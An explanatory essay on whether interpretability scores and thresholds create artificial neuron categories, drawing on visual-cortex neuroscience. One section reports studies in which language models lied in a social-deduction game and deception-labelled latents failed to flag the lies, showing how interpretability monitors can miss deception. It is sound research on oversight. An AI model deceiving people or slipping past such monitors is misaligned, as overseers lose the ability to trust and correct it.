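# Can interpretability methods manufacture the categories they claim to discover?

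## What would it mean for a method to manufacture a category?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what goes on inside a trained neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network gives the right outputs, for example the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, and they are hard to read from the weights. Researchers therefore record what the network's parts do on many different inputs and try to work out what each part is for. Many of their best-known findings are parts that specialize in one thing, such as a neuron for cat faces, a neuron for the sentiment of a review, or an internal direction for the Golden Gate Bridge.

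To manufacture a category is to report separate groups of units where the units really form one continuous spread. A unit is any single element, in a brain or a machine, whose response someone measures. The reported groups are an artifact of the method and would appear even if the network lacked that structure. Neuroscientists have learned that a threshold or a scoring formula can split a smooth population of cells into what look like separate types. They have looked for specialized neurons for far longer than interpretability researchers, who inherited some of their tools. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, trace the practice of measuring how selective a single neuron is to neuroscience.

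### What a neuron computes

An artificial neuron is a small formula. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the pre-activation. A nonlinear function then converts the pre-activation into the neuron's output, its activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

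activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A ReLU neuron with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −1 has a pre-activation of 4 when its inputs are 3 and 1, so it outputs 4. Inputs of 1 and 3 give a pre-activation of −2, and inputs of 1 and 30 give −29, but the neuron outputs 0 in both cases, so someone who sees only the output can't tell them apart. The design is loosely based on a brain cell, whose membrane voltage varies continuously but which fires only when that voltage passes a threshold. Some networks use smoother functions than ReLU, such as GELU, but these also squash negative values close to zero.

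To learn what a neuron responds to, a researcher can vary one property of the input and plot the response against it, which gives a tuning curve. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) gives Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats as the classic example. Many cells fired most when an edge lay at a particular angle, and less and less as the edge turned away from it, producing a bell-shaped curve. The curve has no natural cutoff, so whoever reads it has to decide how far from the peak the neuron still counts as responding to "its" angle. Kriegeskorte and Wei add that the curve describes a neuron without explaining it, since activity also depends on the surrounding context and on the rest of the network.

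### From a recording to a label

An analyst usually produces an interpretability finding by recording activations, computing a score for each unit, applying a cutoff to the scores, and naming each unit that passes. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) is a useful example because it spells out every step of its method for image-recognition networks.

They ran each network on a large set of images labeled, mostly pixel by pixel, with visual concepts such as "lamp" or "grass". For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then scored how well those regions matched each concept's labeled regions by dividing the area the two share by the area covered by either, so the score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. If a unit passed for several concepts,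 they kept only the top-ranked label.

If the unit's regions and the concept's regions have the same total area, a score of 0.04 means that about 8% of each overlaps the other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this cutoff surprisingly low, objects that it is unexplained, and points out that even the best units shown reach only 30%. In the method's favour, 0.04 is well above the score for randomly scattered regions, which would be about 0.005 at most. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors, but report that the ranking of networks stays the same.

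Network Dissection provides its best evidence in a rotation experiment. It replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of those units, which carry exactly the same information, and repeated the analysis. This time it found 80% fewer distinct concepts. The cutoffs were the same both times and can't explain the drop, so something about the original units really does line up with human concepts. But the number of "detectors" depends on the 0.04 cutoff, and each unit appears to match only one concept because the method discards every label except the top one.

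Naming a unit is also provisional. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides interpretability work into decomposing a network, describing its components, and validating the descriptions. It criticizes researchers for often treating the descriptions as conclusions when they were still hypotheses.

### Selective, specialised, separate

A phrase like "cat neuron" can carry three claims of very different strength.

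The weakest claim is that the unit is selective, meaning it responds more to cats than to other things. Selectivity is a matter of degree, and almost any unit is at least slightly selective for something.

A stronger claim is that the unit is specialised, meaning that it is used for cats and little else. Activations alone cannot establish this. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a two-part test for whether part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept appears in the input, and manipulating the part must change the concept's role in the model's prediction. By this test, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before. Passing the test does not show that the part is specialised, because a unit that handled both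 addition and French verbs could meet both conditions for addition. Leavitt and Morcos warn that pictures of the inputs that most activate a neuron can lead people to assume, without such tests, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task.

The remaining claim is that the whole population of units falls into distinct categories, with a gap between cat neurons and other neurons. A network could contain some highly specialised units and still have no distinct categories, if other units covered every intermediate degree of specialisation.

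Heights illustrate the difference. Suppose ten people are 161, 163, 165 and so on up to 179 cm tall, and we call everyone above 170 cm "tall" and the rest "short". Each group has five people, and the group averages differ by 10 cm. Yet the shortest tall person is 2 cm taller than the tallest short person, the same gap as between any other two people next to each other in height. The cutoff would have produced two groups from any set of people with someone on each side of it.

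A second set of ten people has five between 158 and 162 cm and five between 178 and 182 cm. The same cutoff also splits this set five and five. But raising the cutoff from 164 to 176 cm reduces the number of tall people in the evenly spaced set from eight to two, while the number in the set with a gap stays at five. An analyst can also create a gap by accident. If they drop the four people between 166 and 174 cm from the evenly spaced set as "ambiguous cases", the remaining six form two clusters 10 cm apart.

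Real counts can behave like the evenly spaced set. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) reports how many neurons count as specialised as the cutoff on a specialisation score rises. On one set of simple synthetic images, the count falls from 2,536 at a cutoff of 0.2 to 2,124 at 0.3, 555 at 0.5, 29 at 0.7 and 4 at 0.8. On another set, it falls from 1,313 to 50 over the same range. Neither count levels off, as it would if the cutoff were passing through a gap between two groups. The paper uses this sweep to test a different claim, that sparsifying a network (thinning it out) makes its interpretability collapse. The collapse appears at every cutoff, so that comparison looks solid. But a claim that the network "has 555 specialised neurons" would mostly reflect the choice of 0.5 as the cutoff.

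### Where the nonlinearity sits

A cutoff is a kind of nonlinearity, an operation in which equal changes in input can produce unequal changes in output. Nonlinearities can enter inside the network, in the formula of the score, and in the analyst's rule for selecting units. The example of five invented neurons, recorded on mathematical text and on recipes, illustrates all three. The selectivity index in the last column, a common type of score, is the difference between a neuron's two activations divided by their sum.

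| Neuron | Pre-activation, maths | Pre-activation, recipes | Activation, maths | Activation, recipes | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The pre-activations contain no groups. Each of the five neurons has a pre-activation exactly 0.6 higher on maths, and the neurons differ only in their overall level, which falls in equal steps from one to the next.

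ReLU, which is part of the network, then sets C, D and E to zero on recipes. Neurons that respond to both kinds of text now really do differ from neurons that respond only to maths. Later layers receive only the activations, so the zeros are as much a part of their input as any other value. The division is a fact about the network's output, but it doesn't imply that C is wired differently from B. Neuroscientists have had the same argument about "simple" and "complex" cells in the visual cortex.

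The index's formula also distorts the scores. Because it divides by the total response, it gives C, D and E the same perfect score, although their responses to maths are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Neuron E therefore ties for the highest score despite having the weakest response to maths of all five. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which a unit that is silent on the vast majority of inputs and barely active on the rest can get a very high index. Since that study trained networks to be more or less selective, such near-silent units could have produced its results. A check for this was mostly reassuring. In one network, units silent on at least half of the inputs made up more than a tenth of the population only at the most extreme settings, well after accuracy had dropped. In a second network, they became more common as selectivity rose.

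The analyst's selection rule comes last, and changing its cutoff reclassifies neurons even though the network stays the same. With a cutoff of 0.9 on the index, there are three "maths neurons" and two "mixed neurons". With a cutoff of 0.7 there are four maths neurons, and with 0.4 all five qualify.

So when a division first appears in the score or in the selection rule, it may exist only in the analysis, although a cutoff can also happen to fall in a real gap, as it did with the second group of ten people. Telling these situations apart requires comparing the result with a null model, which is a case known to have no gap.

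### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons cannot be given a clear label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds of input that seem unrelated. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions. Its first layer computes a long list of new activations from the model's activations x, each as ReLU(w·x + b). Its second layer reconstructs x as a weighted sum of directions, one for each entry in the list. An entry in this dictionary is a latent, though many papers call it a "feature". Training penalises both reconstruction error and total latent activity, so most latents stay at zero on any given input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024),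 in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The ReLU and the activity penalty belong to the researchers' SAE, so a latent at zero is primarily a fact about the SAE. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the model itself has a boundary at the same point.

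### What rests on a label

Suppose a developer monitors a latent labelled "deception" and takes its inactivity as a sign that the model is being honest. The developer is assuming that the latent is active when the model deceives, but the label may mean only that the latent tracks the topic of deception. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents related to lying and power-seeking, caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A latent that tracks the topic would be active while the model honestly summarised a spy novel, and might be inactive while the model misled a customer about a refund.

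Labels can be wrong even for everyday subjects. Ronge and colleagues examined a latent of the open model Llama 3.1 with the automatic label "references to coffee" and found that it also responds to "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model replaced "coffin" with words like "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. The latent apparently tracks a string of letters. Other labels held up well in their tests, including one for expressions of sadness and another for coffee in a different layer, so reading a label isn't enough to tell whether it is accurate.

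In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested deception labels directly. They had models play a party game in which the player who secretly leads one faction does better by lying about it, and all 38 models lied at least once. In Google's Gemma, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies, though one for secrecy was reliably active. In a version of Llama, turning deception-labelled latents up or down did not stop the lying, but doing the same to a banana latent stopped the model from mentioning bananas. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and some models played only a handful of games.

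A second test, on insider trading, used the overall pattern of latent activity instead of the labels. This pattern did separate responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the latents that differed most had labels like "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data", so the separation may reflect the wording of the prompts as much as any dishonesty.

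## How did a spike threshold turn a continuum of brain cells into two classes?

In 1962 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sorted cells in the cat's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, into two kinds. They flashed bright and dark lines at different places on a screen and recorded when each cell fired. Some cells, which they called simple, had an "on" region where a bright line made the cell fire and a separate "off" region where a dark line did. Complex cells also preferred lines at a particular angle, but they had no separate regions, and both bright and dark lines could make them fire across the same patch of the visual field. Ringach (2004) points out in *Mapping receptive fields in primary visual cortex* that Hubel and Wiesel defined complex cells by exclusion, as cells that did not meet the criteria for simple cells.

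According to the wiring theory that came with the two classes, simple cells get their input from the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex, and complex cells get theirs from groups of simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions. Carandini (2006) describes the standard mathematical models of this wiring. A simple cell takes a weighted sum of the brightness across the image and fires only when the sum exceeds a threshold, which makes it very close to a ReLU neuron. A complex cell adds up the thresholded outputs of several such filters, and the models allow for cells in between.

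### The modulation ratio

Sorting cells by hand takes judgement, so physiologists looked for a number that would do it. They show the cell a drifting grating, a pattern of light and dark stripes moving steadily across the screen. A simple cell fires in bursts as the bars pass over its regions and goes quiet in between. A complex cell keeps firing at a fairly constant rate for as long as the grating moves. The modulation ratio divides the size of the bursts by the size of the steady response:

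modulation ratio = F1 / F0

F0 is the average rise in firing rate above the resting rate. F1 is the amplitude of the sine wave, repeating once per bar, that best fits the firing. A cell's score is the ratio F1/F0, which some papers write as R1/R0. Perfectly steady firing scores 0. For a cell that is silent at rest, the maximum is 2, and firing one very brief burst per bar scores close to that. By convention, cells below 1 are complex and cells above 1 are simple.

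In *Classifying simple and complex cells on the basis of response modulation*, Skottun, De Valois and colleagues (1991) collected ratios for cat and monkey cells from several laboratories. The histogram had two peaks, one on each side of 1, and the resulting classes agreed well with those from Hubel and Wiesel's mapping method. Mata and Ringach (2005) recall in *Spatial Overlap of ON and OFF Subregions* that the field took the two peaks as sufficient proof of two cell populations.

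That reading was reasonable because the peaks were in the data before anyone drew a line between classes, so the cells looked like the second set of ten people in the height example.

### Below the waterline

Most of this evidence came from electrodes outside the cell, which pick up only spikes, the brief pulses a cell sends to other cells when it fires. In *Membrane Potential and Firing Rate in Cat Primary Visual Cortex* (2000), Carandini and Ferster recorded from inside the cells of anaesthetized cats, so they could compare the voltage with the spikes it produced. They analysed 28 cells.

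The cells' resting voltage averaged −63 millivolts. A model with two adjustable numbers described the relationship between voltage and firing rate reasonably well. In this model, the rate is zero below a threshold, which averaged about −54 millivolts, and rises above it by about 7 spikes per second for each extra millivolt. Apart from the scale, this is the ReLU formula. A typical cell's voltage therefore has to rise about 9 millivolts before the cell fires, and smaller responses don't show up in the spikes. Physiologists call this the iceberg effect, because an iceberg is wider below the waterline than above it.

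Carandini and Ferster measured how sharply each cell was tuned to the angle of the stripes by the half-width of its tuning curve, which is how far the grating can turn from the preferred angle before the response falls to half its peak. The average half-width was 38° for the voltage but only 23° for the spikes. The true difference is probably larger, because their gratings were 30° apart, too coarse to resolve a half-width under 17°, and the spike tuning of half the cells was at that limit.

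They also measured each cell's preference for one direction of motion, using the selectivity index formula from the maths-and-recipes example. The average index was 0.28 for the voltage and 0.61 for the spikes. One simple cell resembled neuron C in the invented table. Its voltage response to motion in the less effective direction was about half as large as its response to motion in the preferred direction, which gave an index of 0.34. Motion in the less effective direction produced no spikes, so the spike index was 1.00, the maximum.

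Carandini and Ferster then also computed the modulation ratio from the voltage. The voltage of simple cells was less purely wave-like than their spikes, since the grating also raised the average voltage, and the voltage of complex cells had some wave in it too. When the researchers plotted one ratio against the other, the cells seemed to form a continuum. But they had only 28 cells, and they still expected a larger sample to show two peaks in the distribution of the spike ratio, probably matched by two peaks for the voltage ratio.

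### From one population to two peaks

Mechler and Ringach (2002) argued in *On the classification of simple and complex cells* that a threshold can produce two peaks in the spike ratio from cells whose voltages form a single population.

Suppose the voltage rises and falls as a smooth wave and only the part above threshold becomes firing. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* gives the number that then determines the spike ratio:

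χ = (threshold − average voltage) / amplitude of the wave

If χ is below −1, the whole wave is above threshold and the spike ratio is 1/|χ|. A cell whose average voltage is four amplitudes above threshold has a spike ratio of 0.25, and one at two amplitudes has a ratio of 0.5. In this model, the ratio reaches 1, the conventional border between complex and simple cells, at χ = −1, where the bottom of the wave just touches the threshold. Above χ = −1, the threshold cuts off part of the wave. The ratio is 1.57 when the average voltage is at the threshold, and it approaches 2 when only the tips of the wave are above it.

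A slightly different version makes the distortion easier to calculate. Real voltages jitter, so a cell sometimes fires even when its average voltage is a little below threshold. Over many repeats this rounds off the sharp corner in the threshold rule, and squaring the voltage rise is a convenient approximation to the result. Let the voltage above rest be

V0 + V1 cos(ωt)

where V0 is the average rise, V1 is the amplitude of the wave, and ω sets how fast the bars pass. (This V1 is unrelated to the "V1" in many paper titles, which stands for primary visual cortex.) Call the membrane ratio m = V1/V0. As long as m is at most 1, the voltage never drops below rest, and the firing rate is proportional to

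(V0 + V1 cos ωt)² = V0² + 2·V0·V1·cos ωt + V1²·cos² ωt

Over a full cycle cos² averages one half, and what remains of it is a ripple at twice the grating's frequency, which the modulation ratio ignores. So the average rate is R0 = V0² + V1²/2 and the wave at the grating's frequency has amplitude R1 = 2·V0·V1. Dividing both by V0² gives

R1/R0 = 2m / (1 + m²/2)

A cell with m = 0.24 has a spike ratio of 0.48/1.029, or about 0.47, which is nearly twice m. The class boundary is where the formula equals 1, which gives m² − 4m + 2 = 0. The solution in range is m = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. A cell can therefore count as simple even when the wave in its voltage is much smaller than the average rise.

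The curve is steepest at low m, where the spike ratio rises twice as fast as m. The slope falls to about 1.2 at the boundary between the two classes and 0.44 at m = 1. Beyond m = 1, the voltage drops below rest for part of each cycle and the output there is zero, so the formula changes. The spike ratio then rises slowly from 1.33 towards a limit of 1.70. Cells with m of 0.2 and 0.4 therefore have well-separated spike ratios of 0.39 and 0.74, while cells with m of 2 and 4 have ratios of 1.53 and 1.62.

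Carandini and Ferster give both ratios for six example cells, which allows a rough check of the squaring rule.

| Class by spikes | Membrane ratio | Spike ratio from the squaring rule | Measured spike ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Complex | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Complex | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Simple | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| Simple | 1.84 | 1.51 | 1.54 |
| Simple | 1.92 | 1.52 | 1.73 |

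The rule's predictions have the right general shape but are too low every time, most likely because the rule counts from the resting potential, while the real threshold is several millivolts higher. The third and fourth cells differ by only 0.15 in membrane ratio but by 0.55 in spike ratio, and the class boundary falls between them.

The curve piles cells up at the top, where it flattens, and spreads them out at the bottom. A second peak forms at the bottom only if the population is skewed, with many cells at small values of m and a long tail of cells at large ones. The next table applies the squaring rule to two invented populations of 100 cells. One is spread evenly from m = 0 to m = 2. In the other, the share of cells above any value of m is 0.4/(0.4 + m), so cells get steadily rarer as m rises, with no second peak.

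| Spike ratio | Membrane ratio m | Cells, even population | Cells, skewed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.17 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.17 to 0.35 | 9 | 17 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 0.35 to 0.59 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 to 1.33 | 0.59 to 1 | 21 | 12 |
| 1.33 to 1.70 | above 1 | 50 | 29 |

The even population gives one peak, at the simple end, while the skewed population gives two, with a valley around 1. A physiologist who had only the spikes from the skewed population would probably report two classes. This kind of skew isn't unusual, because a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero, and V0 would be exactly zero in a perfectly linear simple cell.

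### The test in 102 cells

To find out whether real cells behave like the skewed population, Priebe, Mechler and colleagues, including Carandini and Ferster, measured voltage and spikes in 102 cat neurons. In *The contribution of spike threshold to the dichotomy of cortical simple and complex cells* (2004), they tested the modulation ratios for voltage and for spikes separately to see whether each set had two peaks.

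They used Hartigan's dip test, which works on the cumulative curve, a plot of the fraction of cells at or below each score. If the scores have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If they have two, it is steep, then flatter, then steep again. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve that a one-peaked distribution could have. The test then draws many samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which is the borderline case of having one peak. The P value is the share of those samples with a dip at least as large as the observed one. A low P value is evidence for more than one peak, while a high one means only that the test found no such evidence. The test takes one score at a time, so it can miss groups that separate only when several properties are combined.

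P was below 0.02 for the spike ratios and above 0.5 for the membrane ratios of the same cells. The membrane result is much stronger than it would be from the high P value alone, because the sample was clearly large enough to reveal two peaks as distinct as those in the spike ratios. Carandini and Ferster's earlier guess about the voltage was wrong.

Priebe and colleagues also tested whether the threshold could account for the difference. Their predictions of each cell's spike ratio from its voltage response explained 72% of the variation between cells (R² = 0.72). Some cells crossed the class boundary when the stimulus changed, which counts against the idea that the ratio identifies a fixed type. The separation between on and off regions, Hubel and Wiesel's original criterion, also had a distribution with two peaks when computed from spikes and one when computed from voltage.

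Mata and Ringach found that a score's formula can add its own distortion. They flashed small bright and dark dots to macaque monkeys and mapped the responses of 300 cells to each kind of dot separately. They then compared each cell's two maps using five measures of overlap. Four of the measures had distributions across the cells with two peaks or signs of two peaks. The fifth, the distance between the on and off regions divided by their size, had one peak, even though it is arguably the most direct translation of the original definition.

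Mata and Ringach traced the disagreement to what they call a "nonlinear ruler". One of the four measures that showed signs of two peaks was the correlation between the maps, which they computed as the cosine of the angle between them. Interpretability researchers use the same quantity, called cosine similarity, to compare directions in a network. The correlation ignores how strong each map is. If the bright map is an exact copy of the dark one at a thousandth of the strength, the correlation is +1, and flipping the copy's sign changes it to −1 although the cell has hardly changed. Two of the recorded cells responded strongly to dark dots and faintly to bright ones. The faint map was slightly negative in one and slightly positive in the other, and the cells' correlations were −0.56 and 0.18, which would put them in different classes. Mata and Ringach also devised a measure that takes the strength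 of the weaker map into account, and it had one peak.

They then simulated 250 cells, each combining an on unit and an off unit, with the separation between the units drawn from a one-peaked distribution. The simulated cells showed two peaks on the same four measures as the real ones. This null model shows that the measured peaks don't require two populations, though it can't rule them out. One weakness is that the distance measure needs both an on and an off region, so its histogram leaves out cells with only one region, some of which look strongly simple on other measures.

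### Changing the contrast

If a threshold makes the classes, weakening the stimulus should be able to move a cell from one to the other. Suppose a hypothetical cell has a threshold 9 millivolts above rest. A high-contrast grating raises its average voltage by 15 millivolts, with a wave of 5 millivolts on top. The cell never stops firing, and its spike ratio under the plain threshold rule is 5/6, or 0.83, so it is classed as complex. At a lower contrast that halves both numbers, the average rise is 7.5 millivolts, which is below threshold, and only the peaks of the 2.5-millivolt wave cross it. The spike ratio rises to about 1.8, so the cell is now classed as simple, although its membrane ratio is one third in both cases.

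*Complex Cells Increase Their Phase Sensitivity at Low Contrasts and Following Adaptation* reports that the ratios of complex cells rose at low contrast and after adaptation (long exposure to a stimulus, which lowers a cell's voltage), many of them to above 1. Cells that were simple at full contrast kept the same ratio. This fits the threshold account, because the threshold already clips these cells' responses, so their ratios can change little. The paper describes its results as consistent with that account.

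The first of two difficulties with this evidence is statistical. Weak stimuli evoke few spikes, and having few spikes inflates the ratio even if they arrive at random. A single spike gives a ratio of 2, as if the cell were perfectly simple. Ten spikes at random moments give about 0.56 on average, and a hundred give about 0.18. *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex*, which covers mice, cats and macaques, therefore calculates how much the ratio should rise from the loss of spikes alone. In one mouse cell shown in detail, the ratio was above the 99% limit for this effect at every contrast below full, so the change in that cell was more than a counting artifact.

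The other difficulty is that the voltage itself can change. The threshold account predicts that as contrast falls, the spike ratio rises while the membrane ratio stays the same, as in the invented cell. But in recordings from inside complex cells in mice, the membrane ratio rises too. A threshold acting on the output can't cause that, so the input must be changing. A likely source is the cortical circuit. *Complex cells as cortically amplified simple cells* (Chance, Nelson and Abbott, 1999) describes a model in which cells with different preferred positions excite one another. Stronger amplification blends their preferences more, so each cell's response is steadier and keeps less of the original wave.

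This counts against using the contrast experiments as proof of the threshold account, but it does little to restore the case for two separate classes. In the circuit model, simple and complex cells are the same kind of cell with different amounts of amplification, which can vary continuously. Priebe and colleagues' main comparison also still holds, because it compares voltage and spikes recorded in response to the same stimuli.

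The simple/complex label seems more dependable in macaques than the results in cats would suggest. Henry and Hawken (2013), in *Stability of simple/complex classification with contrast and extraclassical receptive field modulation in macaque V1*, found that most complex cells stayed complex as contrast fell. Similar proportions of simple and complex cells changed class near the lowest contrast that evoked a response. However, this stability can't show whether there is a gap between the two classes, since a cell in the middle of a continuum can be just as stable.

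### Is a class made by a threshold still real?

The strongest defence of the two classes is that the threshold belongs to the cell and was not chosen by an analyst. The cells do form a continuum in voltage, but other cells receive only the spikes, so the two-peaked distribution is the one that matters to the rest of the brain. The threshold may also be useful. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* argues, using a standard model of a cell population, that the threshold in simple cells puts information about the angle of edges into a form that is easier to read out. On this view, the fact that the brain made the division with a nonlinearity is a poor reason to call it an artifact.

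That defence works for claims about what cells output. If "simple cell" means a cell whose firing follows the bars of a grating, then many cells are simple and relatively few are borderline under the usual test conditions. But Hubel and Wiesel's theory was about wiring, with simple cells as a separate stage that feeds complex cells. Two peaks in the distribution of spiking responses are poor evidence for that theory if the threshold would produce them even from a continuum of cells.

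Evidence about wiring has to come from elsewhere, and it is mixed. If the two kinds were successive stages, they should be concentrated in different layers of the cortex, but Ringach notes that both kinds, as defined by the modulation ratio, occur in every layer in cats and monkeys. He also points out that properties can vary together along a continuum, just as taller people tend to have larger feet without forming a separate group. He uses this to answer a common argument for separate classes, that simple cells differ from complex cells in other ways, such as firing less at rest. In favor of successive stages, the cat study of contrast and adaptation found its stable simple cells mainly in layers 4 and 6, which receive input from the thalamus.

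A single peak in the voltage doesn't rule out two kinds of wiring either. Two bell curves of equal size and width merge into one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* simulates a cortex in which layer 4 gets input from the thalamus and layers 2 and 3 get theirs largely from layer 4. Most of the simulated layer 4 cells are simple, and most of the cells above them are complex. As in the real recordings, the spike ratios pooled across layers have two peaks, while the membrane ratios have only one even though the programmers built in two differently wired populations.

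In *Hidden Complexity of Synaptic Receptive Fields in Cat V1*, Fournier, Monier and colleagues examined the inputs directly, using recordings from inside cat cells. They found that simple and complex cells both receive a varied mix of inputs, including inputs that behave like complex cells. That fits a continuum better than a strict hierarchy, but they said it was still an open question whether the two classes differ in kind at their inputs.

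## What do selectivity scores measure, and do high-scoring units matter to the network?

A widely used selectivity score in interpretability has the same weakness as the modulation ratio. Researchers compute it from a unit's output, after the nonlinearity has removed part of the signal. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the score from neuroscience for networks that sort images into classes such as "frog" and "truck". For each unit, they averaged the activation over the test images of each class and took the class with the highest average as the unit's preferred class. The score is

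class selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average activation for the preferred class and μ_rest is the average for all the other classes. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. This is the formula from the maths-and-recipes table, with "all the other classes" in place of recipes.

### What a threshold does to the index

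Consider a unit whose pre-activation varies from image to image along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 1 for the preferred class and on 0 for the others. The unit outputs however much of the pre-activation lies above a threshold θ, and zero if none does, which makes it a ReLU neuron with its bias lowered by θ. Its average output for a class centred on μ is

φ(μ − θ) + (μ − θ) · Φ(μ − θ)

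where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. With the threshold at 0, the averages are 1.08 for the preferred class and 0.40 for the rest, so the index is 0.68/1.48, or 0.46.

| Threshold | Average, preferred class | Average, other classes | Selectivity index | Best separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
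| 1 | 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.0085 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

The last column shows how well the output separates the classes. It is the share of preferred images with outputs above a cutoff minus the share of other images with outputs above it, using the cutoff that makes this difference largest.

Before the threshold is applied, the classes are equally far apart in every row. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 nearly doubles the index, because both averages shrink and the smaller one shrinks faster. But the output separates the classes much worse, because the unit outputs zero on 84% of the images in its preferred class.

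### Scoring pure noise

The index can also overstate selectivity, because it uses the same images to pick a unit's preferred class and to measure how strongly the unit prefers it. Even a unit that ignores class will respond most to one class by chance.

How much this matters depends on the number of images per class. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) computed the index on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, or 50 per class. The table gives typical results for a unit that outputs 1 on a random selection of these images and 0 on the rest.

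| Share of images that activate the unit | Active images in the luckiest class | Average in the other classes | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 36 | 25 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 10 | 13 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.99 |

Every unit in the table is pure noise, yet the one that activates least often gets a nearly perfect selectivity score. Choosing each unit's preferred class on half of the images and measuring the preference on the other half would avoid inflating the score by chance.

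The most extreme rows are probably uncommon in image networks. *Selectivity considered harmful* found that most units in its networks were active on at least 80% of inputs. With 1,000 test images in each of ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the noise unit that is active half the time would score only about 0.03. But a high index is weak evidence of anything if the unit is rarely active.

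### The same unit under several measures

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether different selectivity measures agree. It used the responses of units in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

One of their measures was precision, the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to a single class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. A much stricter measure was localist selectivity, which requires every image of a class to activate the unit more than any image outside the class. They also calculated the "best separation" from the table above, which they called maximum informedness.

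In AlexNet's last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units analysed had a selectivity index above 0.9. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9, and none met the localist standard. A researcher could therefore use the same recordings to report that two thirds of these units are highly selective or that almost none are, depending on the measure.

One unit in the preceding layer looked like a detector for Monarch butterflies. Its selectivity index was 0.92, and its precision was 0.98 because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were Monarchs. But those 59 were fewer than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the set, and 72 Monarch images didn't activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues report that, at the activation cutoff best separating Monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the images above the cutoff showed something else.

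That last figure makes the unit sound worse than it is. Only about 1 in 580 of the photographs shows a Monarch, so a cutoff that admits 1% of the other images lets in about 7,200 of them. The unit's best separation was 0.82, which is high and doesn't depend on how common Monarchs are. Gale and colleagues conclude that it responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in Monarchs than in other classes, which makes it selective but well short of a "Monarch neuron".

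The measures can even disagree about which class a unit prefers. Volunteers saw dogs in synthetic images designed to activate one unit, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the unit's preferred class according to the index was "monitor". These results are compatible because the index compares average activations, while the other two methods are based on the strongest activations.

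Some units do meet the strict localist standard. Gale and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to recall several words at once, in which a single unit responds more to every word containing the letter "j" than to any word without it. They also accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a question of terminology.

### Removing the selective units

All of these measures describe when a unit is active. To learn whether the network relies on the unit, researchers ablate it by fixing its activation at a constant, usually zero, and measure how much performance drops.

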